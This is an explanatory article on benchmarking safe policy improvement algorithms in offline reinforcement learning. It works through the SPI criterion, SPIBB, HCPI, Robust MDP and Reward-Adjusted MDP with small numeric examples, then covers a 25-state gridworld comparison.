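# Benchmarking safe policy improvement algorithms on small discrete decision problems

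## What safe policy improvement promises and how it is tested

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect reward. An SPI algorithm takes a policy already in use, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a record of what happened under it, and returns a new policy. The existing policy is called the baseline or the behaviour policy. The promise is that, with high probability, the new policy will perform at least about as well as the baseline. The algorithm learns from the record alone and cannot try anything out first, a setting called offline, or batch, reinforcement learning.

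A guarantee of safe policy improvement is useful when a bad update is slow to show or hard to undo. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of software that runs on many separate devices and cannot be patched quickly, and of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may take years to appear.

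"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SPI methods assume the baseline is safe and compare the new policy with it. These methods do not guarantee that the new policy avoids any particular harm. For example, if the baseline drives a vehicle into a ditch once a week, a new policy that does the same still counts as safe.

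### Decision problems, datasets and estimated models

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), rewards R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state s, takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a next state s′ drawn from the transition probabilities. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s.

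The return of one pass through the problem is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 delayed by ten steps contributes 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The performance of a policy, written ρ(π), is its expected return from the initial state. It depends on the policy and the true MDP, not on any dataset.

The dataset is a list of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The count N(s, a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s. From the counts one builds the estimated model, an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are simply the observed averages:

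P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

R̂(s, a) = (sum of the rewards observed after taking a in s) / N(s, a)

In an invented MDP with a single decision, the decision-maker goes left or right from the start and then reaches a goal (reward 1) or a dead end (reward 0). Left reaches the goal with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.3. The baseline goes left 90% of the time, so its performance is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. The optimal policy always goes left, so its performance is 0.60.

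Now suppose the dataset holds 20 passes, 18 to the left and two to the right. Eleven of the left passes and both of the right passes reached the goal. The estimated model then has P̂(goal | left) = 11/18, about 0.61, which is close to the truth, and P̂(goal | right) = 2/2 = 1, which is badly wrong.

### Why the obvious method can make things worse

The obvious way to use the data is to solve the estimated model as if it were the true one. Laroche and colleagues call this Basic RL and use it as the reference point in the early experiments. In the example, Basic RL returns the policy "always go right". That policy's performance is 1.0 in the estimated model but 0.30 in the true one, little more than half the baseline's.

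Basic RL switches to the right in roughly 15% of datasets with these counts. Both tries to the right succeed with probability 0.3², or 9%, and the remaining cases are those where only one try succeeds and the left passes happen to go poorly. The estimation errors do not cancel out, because maximising over noisy estimates tends to select those that are too high. When luck makes right look worse than it is, the policy stays left and loses nothing, but when luck makes right look better than left, the optimiser selects it.

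More data solves the problem for this one action. With 20 tries to the right and 180 to the left, Basic RL picks the wrong direction in well under 1% of datasets. But a larger MDP can still have other state-action pairs that are rarely tried. If there are 50 such pairs, and each independently has a 9% chance of looking perfect, the chance that at least one does is about 99%. Laroche and colleagues explain Basic RL's failures in their gridworld the same way. The baseline rarely takes some actions, so even a big dataset contains pairs that occur only once or twice, and the learned policy exploits those few observations.

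Overestimating one action also raises the estimates of everything that leads to it, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same mechanism for offline learning in general. A learned policy can select actions with little support in the data, whose value estimates rely on extrapolation, and the error propagates as learning continues. In a small MDP, this can lead the policy through several states towards a reward that rarely occurs.

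State-action pairs with a count of zero need a separate convention because the averages above are undefined for them. Laroche and colleagues tried two starting values for their Basic RL. The optimistic one, which gives untried actions the highest possible value, performed terribly because the policy then favors those actions. They therefore used the pessimistic one, the lowest possible value, in all the results they present. This protects against choosing actions with no data, but not against choosing an action because of one lucky observation, which is the problem SPI methods try to solve.

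### The criterion

An SPI algorithm aims to satisfy

P( ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where both performances refer to the true MDP. The allowed loss ζ is in the units of the return and sets how far below the baseline the new policy may fall. The failure probability δ sets how often it may fall further than that. With ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 in the example above, the new policy must score at least 0.52 in at least 90% of cases.

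Despite the name, the formula does not require improvement, which is why Galesloot and colleagues describe ζ as a slack parameter. An algorithm that ignores the data and outputs the baseline policy satisfies the criterion with ζ = 0 and δ = 0. Any algorithm satisfies it once ζ exceeds the difference between the best and worst possible returns. A useful experiment therefore has to report how much a method improves on the baseline as well as how rarely it does worse, and a useful guarantee needs a ζ small enough that some algorithms would fail the criterion.

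Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) note in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* that, in practice, researchers often fix δ and the algorithm's tuning parameter, then calculate the resulting ζ instead of choosing it directly.

Guarantees also differ in what the probability ranges over. Laroche and colleagues start from a version in which the dataset is given and the true MDP is uncertain, so the probability is a Bayesian posterior over possible MDPs. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) instead fixes the MDP and treats the dataset generated by the baseline as random. Experiments that keep one MDP and redraw the data test the second version, while those that generate a new MDP for every run average over both kinds of uncertainty.

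### Repeated runs on a known model

A single deployment cannot show whether such a promise holds, because a worse result may be one of the failures δ allows and a better one may be luck. Testing the promise requires repeating the experiment many times with fresh data, which small artificial MDPs make possible. These MDPs also match the theory, since existing SPI guarantees largely concern offline learning on problems small enough to tabulate (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025, *Deep SPI*).

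On such a problem the experimenter knows the true transition probabilities and the algorithm does not. Scoring a policy then requires no simulation. The value V(s) of each state under a policy π satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

which is one linear equation per state. For 25 states a computer solves 25 equations and obtains the performance exactly. Scholl and colleagues did this for Wet Chicken, a 25-state problem about a boat above a waterfall. Their baseline has a performance of 29.8, the uniform random policy 20.7 and the optimal policy 43.1.

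Exact evaluation matters most when failures are rare. Laroche and colleagues also ran a helicopter navigation task with continuous states, where they could only estimate a policy's performance. They managed only 300 runs per setting, compared with 100,000 on the small problems, and evaluation error alone made even the fixed baseline appear to do better in some runs than in others. On a small MDP, policies can be evaluated exactly, so one that scores below the baseline is actually worse.

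The protocol of Laroche and colleagues, which later work follows in outline, is a loop:

1. Draw a dataset of a chosen size by running the baseline in the true MDP.
2. Give the same dataset to every method, at every setting of its tuning parameter, and train a policy.
3. Compute each policy's performance on the true MDP and record it.
4. Repeat for the other dataset sizes, then start again with fresh data.

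Their datasets contain from 10 to 2,000 trajectories, or up to 10,000 in the gridworld. A trajectory is one pass from the initial state to the final one. In the experiments on randomly generated MDPs, each repetition starts by drawing a new MDP and constructing baselines for it.

Scholl and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions, and Engelen and colleagues used 1,024. If a method's true failure rate is 5%, the estimate from 10,000 runs on one MDP has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 for 1,024 runs.

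Step 3 of the loop scores every setting on the true MDP, so the experimenter can see which setting works best. Laroche and colleagues chose the reported settings of the competing methods this way, and Scholl and colleagues ran a similar search for each method they compared. Someone with a single real dataset can't choose settings this way, because they don't have the true MDP, and should expect somewhat worse results than those in the papers.

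### Normalised performance

Raw returns mean little across different MDPs, so the papers often rescale them:

normalised performance = (ρ − ρ_baseline) / (ρ_optimal − ρ_baseline)

The baseline scores 0, the optimal policy scores 1, and a policy with a negative score is worse than the baseline. On Wet Chicken, a policy with a performance of 36.45 scores (36.45 − 29.8) / (43.1 − 29.8) = 6.65 / 13.3 = 0.5, so its performance is halfway between the baseline's and the optimal policy's. The uniform random policy scores (20.7 − 29.8) / 13.3, or about −0.68.

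Scores on this scale cannot exceed 1 but can fall far below −1, depending on how close the baseline is to optimal. In the left-or-right example, the baseline is only 0.03 below optimal, so the mistaken policy "always go right" scores (0.30 − 0.57) / 0.03 = −9.

The same effect matters when experiments vary the baseline quality η, which measures where the baseline lies between the uniform random policy (0) and the optimal policy (1). On the normalised scale, the random policy scores −η / (1 − η), which is −0.11 for a weak baseline with η = 0.1 and −9 for a strong one with η = 0.9. A score of −0.5 is therefore worse than acting at random when the baseline is weak, but when it is strong, the same score describes a policy that still covers 85% of the distance from random to optimal. Laroche and colleagues call −0.5 a good performance in their own results at η = 0.9 and add that their theorem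 allows for such a loss.

### The worst runs and the failed runs

A mean over thousands of runs can hide a few terrible ones. The standard remedy is the conditional value at risk, or X%-CVaR, which is the average performance of the worst X% of runs. With 10,000 runs, the 1%-CVaR averages the worst 100. If 40 of these score −1.0 and the other 60 score −0.2, the 1%-CVaR is (40 × −1.0 + 60 × −0.2) / 100 = −0.52. With 1,024 runs, it averages only about ten, so it is much noisier.

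A negative 1%-CVaR shows that some learned policies performed worse than the baseline, but not that a guarantee failed. A run is below-baseline if its policy performs worse than the baseline by any amount, and it violates the guarantee only if the policy falls more than ζ below the baseline. If Basic RL came with an allowed loss ζ of 0.30, its loss of 0.27 in the left-or-right example would make the run below-baseline but would not violate the guarantee. To test a guarantee, one compares the share of runs that violate it with δ. At δ = 0.05, about 500 violations in 10,000 runs are no evidence against the guarantee.

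Engelen and colleagues report that some runs ended below the baseline in three of their five environments, but they stress that every observed loss was within ζ, the permitted loss. One of the three was a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, where ζ was about 41.36 at one setting and 19.09 at a stricter one. Each round pays between −1 and +1, so the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 40. No algorithm could therefore have violated the bound at the first setting.

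The published curves mostly show means and CVaRs, neither of which measures how often a method fails. Two invented methods with 10,000 runs each can serve as an example, with scores and ζ both on the normalised scale.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50 runs at −1.0, 9,950 at 0.20 | 1,000 runs at −0.4, 9,000 at 0.26 |
| Mean | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| 1%-CVaR | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Below-baseline runs | 0.5% | 10% |
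| Violations if ζ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Violations if ζ = 0.3 | 0.5% | 10% |

A and B would look the same on plots of the mean and the 1%-CVaR, but B falls below the baseline twenty times as often as A. Which one is safer depends on the guarantee. With ζ = 0.5, only A ever violates it. With ζ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, only A satisfies it.

The curves can still show that few runs fell below the baseline. A 1%-CVaR at or above zero means that fewer than 1% of runs did, because if 1% or more had, the worst 1% would all be negative and so would their average. Likewise, a 1%-CVaR at or above −ζ means that fewer than 1% of runs violated the guarantee. When the 1%-CVaR is below zero, the share of runs below the baseline could be anything from a handful to nearly all of them, and determining it requires a direct count.

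## The methods in the first comparisons

Laroche and colleagues ran Basic RL and five other methods through this protocol in 2019. Two of the five were new, both versions of SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping). The three older methods were High Confidence Policy Improvement, Robust MDP and Reward-Adjusted MDP. Every method except Basic RL has one number that sets how cautious it is.

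Scholl and colleagues divide SPI methods into two families, a classification they first published in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Methods in the first family, including SPIBB and High Confidence Policy Improvement, restrict which policies the learner may return. Methods in the second, including Reward-Adjusted MDP, allow any policy but penalize actions with little data. Scholl and colleagues put Robust MDP in the first family, which fits its original form, where a safety test can reject the learned policy and return the baseline instead. But Laroche and colleagues reported its results without that test. In that form it only changes how policies are scored, so it has more in common with Reward-Adjusted MDP.

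### SPIBB

A dataset can have many samples of some state-action pairs and few of others, so SPIBB treats them differently. A pair is called bootstrapped if its count is below a threshold N∧, and the new policy falls back on the baseline for those pairs.

The version with a safety proof is Π_b-SPIBB. Π_b is the set of policies that give every bootstrapped pair exactly the baseline's probability. The algorithm searches this set for the policy that performs best in the estimated model, by repeating two steps:

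1. Compute Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards, for every pair in the estimated model.
2. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every bootstrapped action. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the remaining actions, and give the whole sum to whichever of those has the highest Q.

Laroche and colleagues prove that these steps converge to the policy in Π_b that performs best in the estimated model. The steps are policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, with the copying added, so the algorithm runs about as fast as Basic RL.

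Π_≤b-SPIBB is a looser variant that may lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but not raise it. Its second step goes through the actions from the highest Q to the lowest. It gives each bootstrapped action its baseline probability until it reaches the first well-sampled action, which gets all the remaining probability.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single state and four actions, of which actions 1 and 4 are bootstrapped. The table adds Basic RL and, in the last row, the average estimated value under each policy.

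| Action | Estimated value | Bootstrapped | Baseline | Basic RL | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | no | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | yes | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Π_b-SPIBB leaves the probabilities of actions 1 and 4 at 0.1 and 0.2 and gives the other two actions' combined 0.7 to action 3. Π_≤b-SPIBB first assigns 0.2 to action 4, then the remaining 0.8 to action 3, which leaves nothing for action 1. Action 4 has the highest estimated value, so Basic RL always takes it, but the estimate rests on too few observations for either SPIBB variant to raise its probability above 0.2.

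Π_b-SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well sampled, because it moves probability only between well-sampled actions. In the left-or-right example, with 18 tries to the left, two to the right and a threshold of 5, it returns the baseline regardless of how the two tries to the right turned out. Π_≤b-SPIBB also returns the baseline if both tries succeeded. If both failed, its policy never goes right, which is optimal in this example, but the same rule would drop a good action after two unlucky tries. In a one-step problem that mistake reduces the return only slightly, since the baseline rarely took the action, but over several steps the rare action may be the only way to reach a large reward.

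Raising the threshold N∧ moves both variants from Basic RL to the baseline. No pair is bootstrapped at N∧ = 0, and all pairs are once N∧ exceeds every count in the dataset. Soft-SPIBB, a later related method, replaces this sharp cut-off with a limit on how far the policy can move from the baseline, which tightens gradually as data become scarcer.

### The guarantee for Π_b-SPIBB

For data that the baseline collected, Laroche and colleagues prove that Π_b-SPIBB meets the SPI criterion, with failure probability δ, for an allowed loss of

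ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (2 / N∧) × log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ̂(π_new) − ρ̂(π_baseline) ]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is an upper limit on the absolute value of the return, and ρ̂ is a policy's performance in the estimated model.

The square root, which the proof calls ε, limits the estimation error where the data are sufficient. This error is the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities of an action's outcomes. Halving ε requires a threshold N∧ four times as high. The logarithm is there because the limit has to hold for all |S||A| pairs at once and, for each pair, for all 2^|S| subsets of the possible next states. Since log 2^|S| equals |S| log 2, the term for the subsets grows in proportion to the number of states. The failure probability δ matters much less, because lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only about 2.3 to the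 logarithm.

The factor in front converts an error in probabilities into an error in returns. V_max sets the scale, and 1 / (1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95, accounts for errors that can recur at every step. The 4 comes from allowing an error of 2εV_max / (1 − γ) for the new policy, whose return may be overestimated, and the same for the baseline, whose return may be underestimated. Laroche and colleagues suspected that half of this allowance was unnecessary but had no proof. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues later derived stronger guarantees in *More for Less* (2023).

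The last bracket is the improvement that the estimated model predicts, and it lowers ζ. This predicted improvement cannot be negative, because the baseline belongs to Π_b and the algorithm picks the best member. If the predicted improvement were larger than the error term, ζ would be negative and the theorem would guarantee an actual improvement. The bracket also makes ζ depend on the dataset. Scholl and colleagues state the bound without the bracket, which gives a larger ζ that one can calculate before seeing any data.

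Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, had already proved a similar bound for Basic RL. Their bound depends on the largest error limit anywhere in the MDP, so one action observed only once is enough to make it useless. Laroche and colleagues report that this limit would have been 2 in all their experiments. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so a limit of 2 gives no information. The bound from Laroche and colleagues replaces the smallest count in the dataset with a threshold the user chooses.

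The proof doesn't need separate estimates for rare pairs. In the proof, the new policy makes a choice only when a well-sampled action is due. Between those choices it behaves as the baseline would, including when it takes rare actions. The dataset therefore holds at least N∧ examples of what follows each choice, and those examples already include the effects of the rare actions. This works only if the baseline collected the data and the new policy keeps the baseline's probabilities on bootstrapped pairs. Π_≤b-SPIBB changes those probabilities, so the examples no longer match its behaviour, and it has no safety guarantee.

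### High Confidence Policy Improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed a method (HCPI) that tests a learned policy on held-out data. The user sets a minimum performance, such as the baseline's. The algorithm uses one fifth of the trajectories to find a candidate policy and the other four fifths to calculate a lower confidence bound on its performance. If the bound is below the minimum, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

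The difficulty is that the trajectories come from the baseline, not from the candidate. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each trajectory's return:

weight = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_baseline(a | s)

A trajectory gets more weight if the new policy would produce it more often than the baseline, and zero weight if the new policy would never produce it. The average weighted return, which is computed without an estimated model, is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, provided the baseline sometimes takes every action that the new policy takes.

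The drawback is high variance. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action at each of ten steps, and the baseline takes that action half the time. On average, only one trajectory in 1,024 matches the new policy, and it gets a weight of 1,024. Laroche and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the problem. In the Π_b-SPIBB bound, by comparison, ζ grows linearly with the horizon 1 / (1 − γ) if V_max stays fixed.

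Mixing the learned policy with the baseline keeps the weights closer to 1. The version that Laroche and colleagues tested forms eleven mixtures, from the pure learned policy to the pure baseline in steps of a tenth, and returns the mixture with the highest lower bound. They tried three ways of estimating performance and found little difference between them in the gridworld. For the bound, they used Student's t-test:

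lower bound = mean − t × (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of test trajectories and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution. The formula assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. For this reason Thomas and colleagues call the t-test version "semi-safe". They also offer a concentration inequality that needs no such assumption, but it is much more conservative.

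In the left-or-right example, suppose the 20 passes are test data and the learned policy is "always go right". Each pass to the right gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10 and each pass to the left gets 0. Both right passes succeeded, so the estimate is (2 × 10) / 20 = 1.0, as wrong as the one from the estimated model. But this is an average of two 10s and 18 zeros, so with δ = 0.05 the lower bound is about −0.19. The baseline's estimate is 0.65 and its lower bound is 0.46, which is higher than that of any other mixture, so HCPI returns the baseline.

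With a small δ, the method generally favours the baseline, because the baseline's weights are all 1 and its estimate is usually the least noisy. At δ = 0.5, t is zero and the method selects the mixture with the highest estimate. Above 0.5, t is negative, so the lower bound lies above the estimate and the method favours noisy estimates. As δ approaches 1, it selects the candidate with the noisiest estimate, often the pure learned policy.

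Laroche and colleagues searched values of δ from 0.1 to 1 and reported the results for δ = 0.9, which they noted leaves a confidence of only 0.1. By their formula, HCPI at that setting would choose "always go right" in the example, with a bound of about 1.91, compared with 0.80 for the baseline.

Their version also uses the test data differently from the original. Thomas and colleagues test a single candidate, because testing two policies on the same data can double the error rate. Choosing among eleven mixtures on the test data reintroduces that problem. The 2019 HCPI results therefore come from a tuned heuristic and are not evidence against the 2015 guarantee. That guarantee held up in Thomas and colleagues' own trials of a version that updates the policy repeatedly. With δ = 0.05, this version wrongly approved no policies on a gridworld and a marketing problem, and fewer than 0.6% on Mountain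 Car, a standard control task.

### Robust MDP

Robust MDP replaces the single estimated model with a set of plausible ones and looks for the policy whose worst case is best:

π_robust = the policy π that maximises min over M in Ξ of ρ(π, M)

The set Ξ contains every MDP whose transition probabilities for each pair (s, a) differ from the estimates by at most e(s, a) in total, with a similar limit for rewards. The radius e(s, a) has the same form as the square root in the SPIBB bound, but with the pair's own count N(s, a) in place of N∧. Rarely tried actions therefore have a wide range of plausible outcomes and a poor worst case.

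In the left-or-right example, a radius of 0.4 for left and 1.2 for right matches their counts of 18 and 2. A radius of 0.4 allows 0.2 of the probability to move from the goal to the dead end. The worst case is then 0.61 − 0.2 = 0.41 for left and 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 for right, so the robust policy always goes left, which is optimal.

To guarantee safety, however, Petrik and colleagues add a test. The algorithm returns the robust policy only if that policy's worst case beats the baseline's best case, and otherwise returns the baseline. In the example, the baseline's best case is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.83, far above the optimal policy's worst case of about 0.41, so the test rejects the optimal policy. The baseline's worst case is also about 0.41, so it would fail the test even against itself.

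This happened throughout Laroche and colleagues' experiments. In the gridworld, Robust MDP with the test always fell back on the baseline when the dataset had fewer than 50,000 trajectories. That would have left nothing to compare, so they reported the policy without the test, and therefore without its guarantee.

The method's parameter is again a failure probability δ, which determines the radii. A radius of zero everywhere would leave only the estimated model and give Basic RL. A radius of 2 everywhere would make every transition plausible, so the observed transitions would have no effect. But δ has little influence on the radii. For 25 states and four actions, raising δ from 0.05 to 1 shrinks them by only about 6%, because the number of states dominates the logarithm. This would explain why Laroche and colleagues saw little difference between values of δ across that range.

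### Robust baseline regret

The safety test is so strict because it lets the two policies face different models, a bad one for the new policy and a good one for the baseline. Only one model can be true. Petrik and colleagues therefore proposed comparing both policies in the same model and maximising the smallest difference:

maximise over π: min over M in Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_baseline, M) ]

This is robust baseline regret minimisation. In one of their examples, the baseline and a better policy both pass through a state whose outcome is very uncertain. Depending on the model, the baseline earns −10 or 10 and the better policy earns −9 or 11. The safety test rejects the better policy because it compares that policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10. The regret criterion accepts the better policy because it earns 1 more than the baseline in both models. The baseline scores zero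 on this criterion, so the solution scores at least zero and is safe whenever the true MDP belongs to Ξ.

The best policy may have to choose at random. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two plausible models and two alternatives to the baseline. Each alternative gains 1 in a different model and nothing in the other, so neither guarantees an improvement alone, but an even mixture of them gains 0.5 in both models.

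Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large instances. Even finding the worst model for a single fixed policy is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues therefore also gave an approximation, which assumes that the estimated transitions are exact for every action the baseline takes. The baseline's performance is then the same in every model, which leaves an ordinary Robust MDP problem. They tested the approximation on a 36-state grid that represents customers on a website (40 runs) and on a battery-trading problem (5 runs). It did best on the grid when data were scarce, and best in most cases on the battery problem.

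Laroche and colleagues left this method out of their comparison for three reasons:

- The baselines in their experiments take every action in every state with some probability. Assuming no error on the baseline's actions then means assuming no error at all, which is just Basic RL.
- The method takes so much computation that one can check its safety over many runs only on simple tasks.
- To keep its guarantee, the method needs a conservative safety test, which consistently failed in their experiments.

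The strongest reason for leaving out the approximation is that Petrik and colleagues designed it for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, and it doesn't help when the baseline tries every action. The failed safety test is a weaker reason, because Robust MDP and Reward-Adjusted MDP also failed their safety tests and stayed in the comparison with the tests removed. Without the approximation, the 2019 experiments don't show how SPIBB compares with the strongest 2016 method on the kind of baseline that method was designed for.

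### Reward-Adjusted MDP

Reward-Adjusted MDP (RaMDP) comes from an appendix to the same paper by Petrik and colleagues, as a cheaper way to approximate the regret problem. It keeps the estimated transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty from each reward:

R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) − [γR_max / (1 − γ)] × e(s, a)

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The result is an ordinary MDP, which standard methods solve quickly. If the radii e(s, a) are valid, a policy's performance in this adjusted MDP is never higher than its true performance. It is also never higher than the worst case that Robust MDP calculates, so RaMDP is the more pessimistic of the two. The formula allows for the possibility that any estimation error costs the decision-maker the best conceivable future, even if no such future exists in the problem. Petrik and colleagues found the method extremely conservative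 in their own experiments. In its original form it has a safety test like Robust MDP's.

Laroche and colleagues kept the shape of the penalty but made its size adjustable:

R̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − κ / √N(s, a)

They calculated that the theory requires a κ of about 100 on their problems, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. They settled on 0.003, which is more than 30,000 times smaller. They also dropped the safety test because it had failed every time. The RaMDP in their results is therefore a heuristic inspired by the theory but not covered by it.

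In the left-or-right example, going right scores 1 − κ/√2 and going left scores 0.61 − κ/√18. RaMDP goes right until κ reaches 0.825 and always goes left after that. In a longer problem, the penalty applies at every step while the reward may come only once, so the penalties can outweigh the reward at a much smaller κ. The useful range of κ depends on the length of the problem, the size of its rewards and the amount of data, and the method provides no way to determine it.

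At κ = 0, RaMDP is Basic RL. As κ grows, rewards matter less, and the policy eventually takes the route with the smallest total penalty, through the state-action pairs with the most data. That route can differ from the baseline and be much worse. This is the main practical difference from SPIBB, which returns the baseline when it is too cautious. Without a safety test, too much caution in RaMDP or Robust MDP can produce a bad policy. DUIPI and R-MIN, which Scholl and colleagues added in 2022, also penalize uncertain actions.

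## A 25-state gridworld: the first benchmark

Laroche and colleagues first compared the six methods on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and a trajectory ends when it reaches the goal in the top right corner. It can choose to move up, down, left or right. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 75%, in the opposite direction with probability 5%, and to each side with probability 10%. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

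Performance on this grid therefore measures how quickly a policy reaches the goal. The optimal policy scores 0.6, equivalent to arriving on the 11th move every time, though the shortest route takes eight moves. The baseline, a fixed policy that chooses its actions partly at random, scores 0.4, equivalent to arriving on about the 19th move. The gap is 0.2, so a loss of 0.1 in performance is a loss of 0.5 on the normalised scale.

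The datasets came in ten sizes, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories. With 100,000 repetitions, the 1%-CVaR is the mean performance of the worst 1,000 runs. For SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues tried nine values of the threshold N∧, from 5 to 100.

The released code differs from the paper in two small ways. By default, *spibb_utils.py* stops a trajectory after 50 moves, whereas the paper describes trajectories that run until they reach the goal. *spibb.py* treats a pair as well sampled only if its count is above N∧, so a threshold of 5 requires at least six observations. Neither difference is likely to change the ranking.

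### Results with data from the baseline

Laroche and colleagues published these results as curves and heatmaps, without a table of scores, so the comparison below gives only the algorithms' ranking and the approximate differences between them. For HCPI, Robust MDP and RaMDP, they used the best settings they found. The results date from 2019, and Wienhöft and colleagues reran the gridworld with tighter bounds in 2023.

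| Method | Setting | Mean performance | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | none | Above the baseline but far from optimal, and uneven as data grow | Poor, at times even on very large datasets |
| HCPI | δ = 0.9 | Cautious on small datasets, slightly above Basic RL on large ones | Nearly safe |
| Robust MDP, no safety test | δ = 0.1 | Below Basic RL | Below 0.25, off the chart |
| RaMDP, no safety test | κ = 0.003 | Among the best two | Well below the baseline on small datasets |
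| Π_b-SPIBB | N∧ = 5 | Close behind the best two | Slightly below the baseline at 10 trajectories, safe after that |
| Π_≤b-SPIBB | N∧ = 5 | Among the best two | Above the baseline throughout |
| Both SPIBB variants | N∧ = 20 | More cautious on small datasets, near optimal on large ones | Safe |

"Safe" here means that the 1%-CVaR does not fall below the baseline. The SPI criterion is more lenient, since it allows a loss of ζ.

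RaMDP and Π_≤b-SPIBB have the best means but differ in their worst runs. RaMDP produces some catastrophic policies on small datasets despite its good average there, while the worst 1% of Π_≤b-SPIBB runs still beat the baseline on average. Π_b-SPIBB did slightly worse than Π_≤b-SPIBB on both measures, even though it is the variant with the safety proof.

This is probably because the baseline is a fairly good policy, so the actions it rarely takes tend to be poor. Π_≤b-SPIBB can drop a rare action that looks bad, which is usually the right choice, whereas Π_b-SPIBB has to keep taking it as often as the baseline did.

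As expected, larger thresholds made both variants more conservative. The only unsafe results came from Π_b-SPIBB with a low threshold and 10 trajectories. Six observations are not many on a grid this noisy. An action that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding in at most three of six tries, and can then look worse than an inferior alternative. At N∧ = 20, where the code requires 21 observations, the chance that such an action succeeds in fewer than half its tries is about 0.6%.

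The higher threshold slows improvement. If the baseline takes an action 5% of the time in some cell, that action needs about 420 visits to the cell to pass a threshold of 20, compared with about 120 for a threshold of 5. Ten thousand trajectories supply enough visits to the important cells for both variants to get close to optimal, even at N∧ = 20. With ten trajectories, they can change little of the baseline.

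### Why more data did not steadily help Basic RL

Basic RL's mean performance does not rise steadily with dataset size, and its worst runs are bad even with datasets that seem large enough for 25 states and four actions. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to actions the baseline rarely takes, which may appear only once or twice even in a large dataset.

A single observation is dangerous because the estimated model assigns its outcome a probability of 1. From the cell just left of the goal, going right reaches the goal 75% of the time, while going left reaches it only when the move reverses, which happens 5% of the time. If the dataset contains only one attempt to go left from this cell, and that attempt reversed, then going left always reaches the goal in the estimated model, so Basic RL chooses it over going right. In the real environment, the resulting policy moves away from the goal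 75% of the time from this cell.

An action with no data is less risky than an action observed only once, because Basic RL starts with pessimistic values. More data can therefore make the policy worse by moving a state-action pair from zero observations to one. The estimate becomes reliable only after several more observations.

*spibb.py* contains a function that calculates how many pairs to expect at this awkward stage, for datasets of 1 to 10,000 trajectories. If a pair turns up in a trajectory with probability d, the chance that n trajectories contain it exactly once is approximately

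n × d × (1 − d)^(n − 1)

This chance is highest when n is about 1/d, where it reaches roughly 37%. The table gives it for four invented pairs.

| Chance of appearing in a trajectory | 10 trajectories | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 39% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 37% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 37% |

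At each dataset size, some state-action pairs are near the point where they do the most harm. A hundred times more data gives reliable estimates for the common pairs, but it also adds rarer pairs that appear only once or twice. The harm at a given size depends on how many pairs of each rarity the baseline produces and how much damage they can do, so the curve need not rise smoothly. The SPIBB variants avoid most of the problem because a pair seen once or twice falls below every threshold in the experiment, and neither variant may raise the probability of such a pair above the baseline's.

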